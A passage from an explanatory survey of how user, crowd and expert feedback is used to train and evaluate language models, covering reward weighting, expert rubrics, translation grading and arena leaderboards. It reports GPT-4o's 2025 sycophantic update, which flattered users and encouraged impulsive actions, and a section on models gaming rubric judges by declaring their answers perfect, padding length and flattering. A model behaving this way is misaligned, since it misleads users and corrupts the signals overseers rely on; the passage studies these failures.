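Collecting more comparisons from the same mix of people would only measure the 58% more precisely. When users make up 80% of that mix, counting each expert comparison twice would produce an exact tie. A developer also can't tell from the pooled figure whether everyone was slightly unsure or two groups held opposite views. By recording who made each comparison, the developer can fit a separate score for each group and look for large gaps. Experts should probably decide whether a drug is safe, but if the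 question is which birthday message sounds warmer, the users' preference may be what the developer wants to learn.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

A chatbot's users also give feedback, most simply by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Users know what they wanted from a prompt, whereas hired labellers had to guess, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged. But users usually react to one answer without seeing an alternative, often before finding out whether its advice works. The users who click may also not be representative of all users.

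Training a model on user ratings can contribute to flattery. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a new reward. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

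For example, suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the main reward but two points higher on the user reward. If the user reward has a weight of 0.2, the flattering answer scores lower overall, since 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4. Raising that weight to 0.4, without changing either reward, puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company said user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had likely amplified the problem. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI didn't give results for a version without the thumbs data, so we can't tell how much that data contributed.

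Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers, chosen for their experience in designing model behaviour, reported that the model felt slightly off. But a small trial with users had gone well, and OpenAI went ahead, a decision it later called wrong. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this one could easily have rewarded the same flattery as the training did, a problem close to the one the 2019 researchers had warned about. The testers' objections were vague, and none of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured flattery, so the company had no figures to weigh against the good results from users.

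Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics looked good. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that users later regret, but it should help less with errors they never discover.

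### Demonstrations and corrections

A demonstration can teach a model something that is missing from all its own answers. But people can often recognise a better answer than they could write, and a model that imitates demonstrations also learns the mistakes in them.

Correcting a model's answer takes less work than writing a new one. A doctor reviewing a medical answer, for example, changes only the bad sentence, which shows where the problem was. The doctor presumably prefers the new version, so the correction also provides a comparison between two answers that differ only in that sentence.

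Neither kind of feedback gives the reason for the change. If the doctor replaces "ibuprofen" with "paracetamol", the model might learn something about blood thinners, or only that paracetamol is the better word in answers about headaches. More corrections could settle this, but the doctor can state the rule more quickly.

### Machine teaching

In machine teaching, a person who knows the subject plans what the model will learn. This makes the most of an expert's ability to state rules. In the earlier example of 1,000 tumours that differed only in size, active learning needed about ten labels to find the cut-off between benign and malignant. A teacher who already knows the cut-off needs to show the model only two tumours, the largest benign one and the smallest malignant one. The model puts its boundary between them and classifies all 1,000 correctly.

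The teacher must know both the rule and how the model will generalise from the examples. A doctor who can recognise a malignant tumour but can't say where the cut-off lies could still answer an active learner's questions, but couldn't pick out those two tumours. Real concepts are also rarely this simple, so machine teaching is usually more like planning a course. A dermatologist teaching a model to tell psoriasis from eczema might work like this:

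1. Divide the problem into parts that have names, such as scaling, the sharpness of the rash's edge and its position on the body.
2. Choose and label examples of each part, and train the model to recognise them.
3. Train the model to make a diagnosis from those parts.
4. Examine its mistakes. If two rashes look different to the dermatologist but have the same description in the model, the model needs another feature. If the description is right but the diagnosis is wrong, it needs more examples or a corrected label.

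In the last step, the dermatologist can point out that the model has no way to represent what distinguishes the two rashes, whereas an ordinary label would show only that the diagnosis was wrong.

### Turning expert advice into a change in the model

Most experts don't train models themselves, so an engineer has to turn what they say into a technical change. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) classifies these changes by the kind of feedback the expert gives and by what the engineer changes in response. Domain feedback is a general statement about how the model should behave, while observation feedback concerns particular cases. The engineer may change the data, the loss that training minimises, or the set of models that training can choose from.

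| | Change the data | Change the loss | Change the possible models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain feedback | Add rotated pictures, because orientation shouldn't matter | Add a penalty for treating groups unequally | Edit a weight in a simple model |
| Observation feedback | Add cases that the expert has labelled | Make mistakes on certain cases cost more | Add a feature that separates two cases |

The same advice can lead to different changes. In one of their examples, a public official says that a project serving more people should have a better chance of funding. The engineer could add or remove examples to strengthen that pattern. Alternatively, the engineer could minimise

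old loss + λ × penalty for breaking the rule,

where λ sets how much the rule matters, or could allow only models in which a larger population never lowers the chance. The extra examples merely encourage the pattern, and the penalty lets the model break the rule if the data favour doing so strongly enough. Only the restriction guarantees that the model follows it. An engineer therefore needs to ask whether the official meant a tendency or a requirement.

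Chen and colleagues also imagine a lawyer advising on a model that predicts reoffending. If the lawyer says the data include too few people from a minority group, the engineer can collect more cases or give the existing ones more weight. If the lawyer says some factor usually matters little, the engineer can penalise the model for relying on it. A lawyer who has only a general sense of what the model should not do may find it easier to answer questions about pairs of cases, and the engineer can estimate a rule from the answers.

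One rule can replace thousands of labels, but if the rule is wrong, it can do as much damage as thousands of wrong labels. For example, if an expert states that everyone under 18 should get a negative label, the engineer can label all the minors in a dataset at once, including any exceptions the expert forgot. It's worth testing a rule on real cases before training on it. The classification is more a guide to what engineers could do than evidence that doing so works with experts. Chen and colleagues found that common methods of changing data rarely involved asking non-technical experts, such as doctors or lawyers, for guidance.

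### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric turns an expert's standards into a reward. A language-model judge, meaning a language model that grades outputs in place of a person, checks an answer against each criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the basic formula:

reward = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j,

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. They gave essential points a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

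For the question about ibuprofen, the rubric might require a warning about bleeding (essential), a safer painkiller (important) and a list of symptoms to watch for (optional). The pitfall might be telling the person to stop taking the blood thinner. A short answer that contains only the warning, and so avoids the pitfall, scores (1.0 + 0.9) / 2.9 = 0.66. A fuller answer that meets the first three criteria but also tells the person to stop the blood thinner scores 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69. The more dangerous answer scores higher because it meets more criteria, so a doctor has to think about the weights as well as the list.

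Experts can also supply the material for a rubric by explaining their ratings. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites questions to get better search results. Subject-matter experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained why each had worked or failed. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria: keeping the question's meaning, keeping its important names, making it more specific, and writing it cleanly. During training, a language-model judge scored each rewrite from 0 to 2 on each criterion.

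Part of the benefit comes from having more possible scores. Bansal and colleagues used a training method in which the model attempts each task eight times and learns from attempts that score above or below the group's average. With a pass-or-fail reward and a 10% chance of passing, all eight attempts fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and the model learns nothing from them. In their experiment, scores within a group differed 6.5% of the time with a pass-or-fail reward and 44% of the time with the new one. Two measures of search quality improved by up to 6% and 6.7%. The new reward also included an automatic search score, so the improvement can't be credited to the experts' criteria alone. The researchers work at the investment firm Vanguard and had financial documents in mind, but they tested the method on general-knowledge questions.

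### Measured gains

The largest reported gains from expert-written rubrics come from Surge AI, a company that sells expert data. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company had domain experts write 10 to 40 criteria for each of 1,000 prompts, mostly about business writing, scheduling and similar work. A second expert reviewed each rubric, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

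The rubric writers also tested their criteria on the judge. They graded an answer by hand and checked that the judge gave the same verdict, then edited the answer so that the correct verdict changed and checked that the judge's changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, but the judge flagged "his heart", so the writer had to define the term more precisely. Rubric writers also had to work out what the user really wanted. If someone fluently summarises an economics article in Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish, a rubric based on too literal a reading of the request would reward a beginner's vocabulary list.

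After training on about 900 of these prompts, a small model met 73.4% of the criteria on new prompts, up from 57.9%. A model about 60 times larger met 73.9% without this training. The small model also improved on two outside tests, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. These results come from a single training run. They show that the method works, but not how much the expertise added, because Mehta and colleagues didn't train the same model on rubrics from non-experts or from a language model.

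At Meta, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had experts write only some of the rubrics. In *AdvancedIF*, they trained one model on thousands of expert rubrics to write new ones, and another on experts' verdicts to apply the rubrics. The second model's agreement with human verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect. Using both models, they raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on the AdvancedIF benchmark from 51.4% to 58.1%.

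He and colleagues got better results by rewarding only answers that met every criterion than by rewarding the share of criteria met (58.1% against 53.6%). Mehta and colleagues rewarded the share and argue that partial credit is one reason rubrics work. The difference may come from the models' starting points. Maverick already met every criterion on about half of the AdvancedIF prompts, so it often received the full reward. If the small model met each criterion 57.9% of the time independently, it would meet all 19 criteria of a typical rubric about three times in 100,000 attempts, and would have almost nothing to learn from. AdvancedIF also counts only answers that meet every criterion, which favours a model trained with the all-or-nothing reward.

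### Whether experts have to write the rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained models on the same 3,500 medical questions, using several kinds of feedback to compare them. They then scored the models on 1,000 other questions from HealthBench, the test with criteria written by physicians.

| Training feedback | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
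| A judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics worked no better than those a language model wrote from reference answers. Without the reference answers, the model's rubrics did worse, so the expertise in those answers seems to matter more than who writes the rubric. An expert who provides or checks a good answer may be able to leave writing the rubric to a model. However, the test also uses rubrics, which probably gives an advantage to models trained on them.

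Other comparisons favour human-written rubrics more clearly. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, and in many pairs the worse answer was longer or more polished. Judges that wrote their own rubrics chose the better answer about 58% of the time, and human-written rubrics raised this by about 27 percentage points. The people who wrote those rubrics hadn't seen the answers, so they couldn't have tailored their criteria to them. But the study measured judging, and a better judge doesn't necessarily improve a trained model by as much.

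Model-written rubrics seem to fall short of human-written ones mostly in details that someone learns by doing the work. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that model-written medical rubrics lacked the clinically grounded criteria found in human-written ones. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five domain experts rated model-written rubrics for software agents 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5, only slightly below the 4.4 to 4.6 they gave expert-written ones. The model-written rubrics sometimes missed unusual cases, such as a website limiting the number of requests.

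Experts can also improve a rubric by providing examples of good work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes rubrics for scientific writing that initially led a judge to prefer a model's text to expert writing. The rubrics were long checklists of content, so they rewarded sections that crammed in a whole paper. The researchers had a language model revise the instructions for generating rubrics, using the cases where the judge had ranked the expert's text lower. By the fourth revision, the judge preferred the experts' writing.

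### How models exploit rubrics

A model in training learns whatever raises its score, including ways to fool the judge. In early runs, the model trained by He and colleagues added claims that its answer was perfect and followed all instructions, which led the judge to give it high scores. The researchers fixed this by adding two criteria, one against such self-assessment and one against answers that broke off mid-sentence. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery and excessive length as other known exploits.

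Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained a model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge, and had three stronger models check the results. At regular intervals, they calculated what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the judge were rejected by all three checkers. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

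The judges mostly made three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points the answer only implied, or accepted a point that was on topic but wasn't the one required. Limiting each criterion to one requirement should reduce the first kind.

A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. In medicine, judges using the rubrics preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of questions, but the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared answers without the rubrics. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

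The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% went to checking facts or avoiding faults. A model can therefore score higher by adding material, even if some of it is wrong. Language models wrote these rubrics, but the physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria also put 76% of the weight on things to include. Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong. Language models also checked the answers, and doctors might have judged them differently.

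*Autorubric* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in a smaller experiment that trained a model on expert-written criteria. Style and format improved most, while the model still failed some criteria about facts. The average score started to fall after the third of five passes through the data.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some of the rubric's criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to succeed with a fixed template. This may reduce formulaic answers, but it can't penalise faults that no criterion covers. To find those faults, developers need people who know the subject to read some answers without the rubric, and to keep doing so during training because the model's ways of earning points will change.

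## Evaluation by users, crowd workers and experts

Evaluation means measuring how good a model is, which includes finding faults that a rubric missed. People write test items, set a human baseline (the score people get on the same items), grade the model's outputs, and report what happens when they use the model themselves.

Experts need to write the test items when the right answer isn't common knowledge, but users are better placed to supply the questions people actually ask. A human baseline should come from the people the developer wants to compare the model with, since a model that beats the public at tax law may still be worse than an accountant. Graders need expertise when they couldn't see the faults without it. Only users can report whether a system helped them, and they need to be professionals only if the system is for professionals.

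### How marked errors become a score

Machine translation is a useful case because several groups have graded the same translations. In 2018, a Microsoft team reported that raters saw no significant difference between its system's Chinese-to-English news translations and a professional's. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) questions the choice of raters and what they were shown. The raters were bilingual crowd workers who judged sentences in isolation, so they couldn't notice, for example, that a system had translated the same name two different ways.

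Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, took ten sets of translations in each of two language pairs from WMT 2020, a yearly translation competition. Most of the sets came from machines, but people had produced three of the German ones and two of the English ones. The researchers compared four kinds of grading:

- The competition's own scores came from crowd workers for Chinese to English, and from a mix of researchers and translators for English to German.
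- Other crowd workers scored each segment (usually a sentence) from 0 to 6.
- Six professional translators used the same scale from 0 to 6.
- Six other professional translators marked individual errors.

The last method turns errors into a score like this:

1. The translator reads the segment within its document and highlights up to five errors.
2. The translator gives each error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity.
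3. A major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1. Minor punctuation errors add only 0.1, and matters of pure taste add nothing. A segment too garbled to analyse gets 25 points.
4. The segment's score is the average of three translators' totals, and the system's score is the average over all segments. Lower is better.

Suppose the first translator finds a major mistranslation, an awkward phrase and a quotation mark in the wrong style, for a total of 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1 points. The second finds only the mistranslation and calls it minor (1 point), and the third finds the mistranslation and the awkward phrase (6 points). The segment's score is the average, 13.1 / 3, or about 4.4.

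Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still separated the systems. With this weight, five awkward phrases count as much as one mistranslation, which may be reasonable for news but would be a poor rule for medicine leaflets.

The table shows how some of the translations ranked (1 is best).

| Translation | Competition | Crowd, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals marking errors |
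|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| German, human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| German, best machine (Tohoku) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| English, human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| English, best machine (VolcTrans) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English, THUNLP's machine | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Both groups of professionals put every human translation ahead of every machine. The crowd workers did not, although they used the same scale as one of the professional groups. The choice of raters therefore affected the ranking more than the choice between scoring and marking errors did. (The professionals also had three people rate each segment and the crowd only one, which would have made the crowd's scores noisier.)

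Linguists produced Human P by rewording an existing translation as much as they could. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers marked it down because they prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. But the competition's own raters for German, who included translators, ranked it last. They gave on average fewer than one rating for every two segments, and expertise probably can't make up for so few ratings.

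The study used the marked errors as the standard for judging everything else. A separate group of professionals reached nearly the same ranking without marking errors, which gives some support to that choice. But both groups were translators, and ordinary readers might care less about some of the same faults.

Professionals also differ in how strict they are. Among those marking errors in English, the harshest gave 79% more penalty points than the most lenient. This had little effect on the ranking because each translator graded all ten versions of the same documents. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking would need about 950 rated segments per system for German and 3,700 for English, and that it was better to rate three sentences from each of many documents than to rate fewer documents in full.

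### Translators and bilingual assessors in 2026

Machine translations have since become much better, which makes the remaining errors harder to find. In *Beyond Prompts* (October 2026), Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues compared two groups of annotators on 600 English-to-Russian translations that scored an average of 9.3 out of 10. The 35 experts were professional translators who had passed an editing test and an interview. The 82 assessors were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but needed no training in translation. Both groups learned the marking scheme from the same materials.

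Three experts marked every translation. The researchers used two of the experts as references and measured how well the third expert, and everyone else, matched each of those two. Two marks counted as a match if they overlapped by at least one character.

| Annotators | Share of the reference expert's errors they found | Share of their own marks that matched | Share of severe errors found | Agreed on the better of two translations |
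|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 46.8% | 44.3% | 65.3% | 75.3% |
| Assessors who saw two translations together | 39.3% | 47.1% | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| Assessors who saw one at a time | 31.8% | 46.4% | 49.8% | 65.0% |
| The competition's annotators | 12.3% | 61.9% | 26.6% | 42.7% |

The experts, who also saw two translations together, each marked fewer than half of the errors that another expert had marked. Most of the marks were for minor faults, which a careful translator could reasonably mark or leave unmarked. They agreed more often on severe errors, but one expert still missed about a third of those that another had marked. A single expert's marks are therefore an unreliable standard for judging good translations.

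Showing assessors a second translation costs almost nothing, and it raised the share of errors they found by 7.5 percentage points, halving the gap between them and the experts. The competition's annotators did much worse, but they used a different marking scheme and spent about 68 seconds per segment, compared with medians of 5 minutes for assessors and 14 for experts. Time spent may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of expertise.

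Marking 10,000 translations once would cost about $48,900 with experts and $6,500 with assessors. For the price of one expert, a developer could have seven assessors mark each translation. Popov and colleagues didn't test whether seven assessors together would match an expert. That would depend on whether the assessors overlook the same errors.

### Rating stories

Unlike a translation, a story has no source text to check it against. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had Mechanical Turk workers and three English teachers rate 200 short stories by human writers and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model whose stories often strayed from the prompt. The workers came from English-speaking countries and had good approval records. Both groups rated each story from 1 to 5.

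| Raters | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance to the prompt, human | Relevance to the prompt, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one kind of story | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd, both kinds side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one kind at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The first row gives a range because the researchers repeated the task with new workers on three days. On the third day, human stories and GPT-2's stories scored almost the same for relevance. A researcher who ran the task only on that day could have concluded that GPT-2 kept to the prompt as well as people did.

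Many workers were rushing. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story, whereas the teachers averaged 70 seconds on human stories and 87 on GPT-2's. But the side-by-side result shows that workers could see the difference when they had something to compare. People who see only incoherent stories may start to rate them more generously.

The teachers' advantage over the crowd workers is also hard to interpret because some of it comes from practice with the task. The same three teachers rated all the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later, so they already had a standard in mind when they rated GPT-2's. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most crowd workers rated only one or two stories. The teachers were also surprisingly cheap, at $187.50 for three ratings of each of 200 stories, compared with $144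 for the crowd workers.

Even experts can be inconsistent on a question this open. When two of the teachers rated disputed stories again, one contradicted their own earlier rating in about 20% of cases. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) hired professional copy-editors to mark faults in news articles and short answers, and to say whether each text was "slop" (the generic, low-quality writing associated with AI). For any two of the three editors, 64% to 80% of the marked passages in the articles overlapped, but their agreement on whether a text was slop overall was close to chance (kappas of −0.12 to 0.11). Editors seem to notice similar faults but weigh them differently, which is a good reason to collect the faults and set the weights openly, as in the translation score.

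*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites work in which crowd workers tended to judge a text by its form rather than its content. This weakness matters more as models improve, because almost everything they write now has good form.

### How a public arena turns votes into a ranking

In a public arena, users ask their own questions. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast around 240,000 votes.

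The arena ranks models with the same preference formula used to train reward models, but it fits one score for each model instead of one for each answer. It doesn't rank them by share of wins, which would be misleading because some models face weaker opponents.

The scores use the same scale as chess ratings, on which a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time and a 200-point lead means 76%. The site shows some pairs of models more often than others, so each vote from a common pair counts for less. Each score has a margin of error, and a model ranks below another only if their ranges don't overlap. If model A's range is 1,300 to 1,320, B's is 1,295 to 1,310 and C's is 1,280 to 1,290, A and B share first place and C is third.

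The formula assumes that if A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A will beat C 76% of the time. This may not be true if people like A and C for different reasons. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that the assumption that each model has one score fails when two models are similar.

### How far arena voters agree with experts

Chiang and colleagues had two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley, rejudge a sample of 160 arena comparisons. The experts didn't know which model had written which answer and spent three to five minutes on each comparison, checking facts with a search engine. The paper reports "high agreement rates (72% to 83%)" between users and experts.

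These percentages need the correction for chance that kappa makes. GPT-4-Turbo was in every comparison and usually won, so two people who voted at random, but favoured it as often as these people did, would agree most of the time. The last column below gives that figure, worked out from how often each group chose GPT-4-Turbo. (It treats every vote as a choice between two answers, so ties could change it.)

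| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Who agreed | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Users and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Users and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Users and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Users and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 76% |

An individual user's vote is fairly weak evidence of which answer an expert would choose. Chiang and colleagues attribute much of the gap between users and experts to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Users and experts still agreed on the overall result, all preferring GPT-4-Turbo by a wide margin. But as with crowd labels, more votes don't remove a bias that most voters share. When models are as closely matched as today's leading ones, a small shared preference could decide their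 ranking.

In this literature, "expert" usually means a graduate student. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used 58 "expert-level" judges, most of them students, because they were considered more skilled than average crowd workers. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) reports that rankings based on 3,355 votes from what appears to be the same group were much more robust than rankings from crowdsourced arenas. But the judges compared only six models, ranging from GPT-4 to the far weaker LLaMA-13B, so the models were easy to rank correctly.

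### Criticisms of the arena, and the replies

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in the arena that it had tuned to please voters and that differed from the version it released. Willison (2025) quotes the arena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer and that the arena would update its policies. Surge AI, which sells expert annotation and so has an interest in the result, later reviewed 500 of the arena's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If each vote is a choice between two answers, random choices would have agreed with Surge AI about as often as the voters did, which is hard to reconcile with the arena's sensible overall rankings. The disagreement rate may have more to do with which votes the company reviewed or how it treated ties.

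Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticized the arena more broadly in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked at Cohere, which also enters models in the arena. They found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Companies also receive data from the battles their models take part in. Google and OpenAI had received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data, compared with 29.7% for 83 models with downloadable weights combined. The arena had also quietly retired 205 of 243 public models.

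Arena data are valuable to developers. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that a developer can train a model for the arena's questions and voters, but not that the model improved at anything else.

The argument over private testing is partly about how much luck can raise the best score. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a rebuttal, objects to a simulation in which testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The rebuttal's own simulation of 50 identical entries found negligible differences. A rough calculation supports the rebuttal on this point. The best of 20 equally good entries will beat the average by about 1.9 times the random error in a score. With 2,000 votes per entry, that error is about 8 points, so luck adds about 15 points.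 For luck to add 100 points, the error would have to be over 50.

However, a company's entries differ from one another. If one version is chattier and voters like chatty answers, its lead is real and will last through any number of new votes. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* promised to state that every developer may test several versions, and to mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if its developer had tested more than ten versions at once. The new votes would correct for luck, but not for the advantage of having picked the version that voters like best. LMArena also pointed out that it publishes scores only for released models. Willison replied that this misses the point, because hiding the other scores lets companies cherry-pick. Publishing every score, as Singh and colleagues recommend, would at least show how many attempts a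 high score took.

Another problem is that voters' standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote. The researchers identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people. The stronger model's win rate didn't change during 2024.

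People judging an answer by itself seem to compare it with what they are used to, much like the raters who saw only GPT-2's stories. A company that tracks thumbs-up ratings could therefore see them fall even though its product hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues reduced the trend from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19 by using votes on other unchanged models from the same month as a reference.

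Some newer arenas require more effort or expertise from their voters. *SocialArena* (2026), which tests role-playing, gives annotators detailed criteria and requires a reason for every preference. The longer answer won only 51% of the time, though this may be partly because the answers were short and similar in length. *LitReview Arena* (2026) collects experts' votes on literature reviews. Consulting experts about every new system would be too expensive, so it turns their votes into a fixed dataset for testing later systems. However, those systems may make mistakes that the experts never saw.

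### Tests that experts write

Experts can also write the test itself. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) describes POLLUX, a test of Russian-language models. Ten panels of specialists, including editors, translators and scientists, wrote 2,100 tasks without copying from the internet or books, so that models couldn't have seen them in training. A typical task took two hours, paid at $10.73 an hour, and reviewers sent 16% back for revision. The panels also wrote the grading criteria, most of which use a scale from 0 to 2.

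People averaged 1.55 on this scale and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 1.54, but the gaps between people and models were much larger on some tasks. On problem-solving, people scored 1.70 and no model scored above 1.18, while on giving advice, people scored 1.52 and the two best models scored 1.71. The models are from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but a single human average would be just as uninformative today.

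GPQA, published in 2023, is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry with two human baselines. The questions were written and checked by 61 people hired through Upwork who had or were studying for a PhD. Specialists in a question's own field got 65% right, or 74% leaving out mistakes they later recognised. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they spent more than half an hour on each question and could search the web.

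Even with a score of 74%, the missed questions may include faulty ones as well as hard ones. Developers usually report scores on a subset called Diamond, which contains 198 questions that specialists tended to get right and most outsiders got wrong. The outsiders' answers helped to select those questions, so their low score on the subset isn't a fair baseline. The best models passed 90% on Diamond in late 2025, and the subset no longer distinguishes well between them.

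Multiple-choice questions can't test whether a model gives useful advice. OpenAI's HealthBench instead uses 5,000 health conversations. 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote the grading criteria, and a language model applies them. When HealthBench was released in May 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 60%. Physicians also tried to improve on models' answers, and could improve those from September 2024 models but not those from April 2025 models. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because physicians don't normally write long chat messages.

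GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, tests models on producing finished work, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote the tasks and completed them. Others from the same occupation then compared a model's version with the professional's, without knowing which was which. Two graders agreed about 71% of the time. At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

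When ties count as successes, equal performance requires a score above 50%. If two equally good professionals tied in a tenth of comparisons, each would win or tie 55% of them. The tasks also come with clear instructions and all the necessary files, whereas a lawyer may spend much of the day working out what a client needs.

Results like these depend on which people provide the baseline. In the translation study, the best human translation into German had 0.75 error points per segment and the heavily reworded one had 1.41, compared with 2.02 for the best machine translation. A machine translation scoring 1.2 would have been better than the reworded human version but worse than the best one.

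### Which evaluators can support which claim

| Claim | Suitable evaluators | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer this model | Users comparing anonymous answers | Voters reward style, and some groups of users don't vote |
| The text is clear and on topic | Crowd workers comparing texts side by side | Workers rush, or have no standard to compare with |
| The answer is correct and complete | Experts marking errors | One expert misses much of what another finds |
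| The work is as good as a professional's | Professionals comparing it with colleagues' work | The colleagues' work is weak, or the task leaves out hard parts of the job |
| The advice helped | Users, some time later | Users never discover some of the errors |

Users, crowd workers and experts can't simply replace one another as evaluators. Experts can mark every error in a story, but they can't establish that the public will enjoy it. Even a million votes for a medical answer don't show that the dose is right. Arena votes don't necessarily show what the public likes either, because Chiang and colleagues expected most of their users to be hobbyists and researchers. They also measured helpfulness but not safety. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) similarly criticizes such rankings for putting little pressure on models to be correct or honest and for hiding differences between tasks.

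A developer can often combine the groups by having users supply the questions, since they know what they need, and experts grade a random sample of the answers. The experts see the new model's answers next to those of an older, unchanged model, without knowing which is which, and at least two experts mark the errors in each answer. If users and experts prefer different models, the developer can check the marked errors to see whether users overlooked something dangerous or experts were objecting to a matter of taste.

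## Non-experts judging work beyond their knowledge

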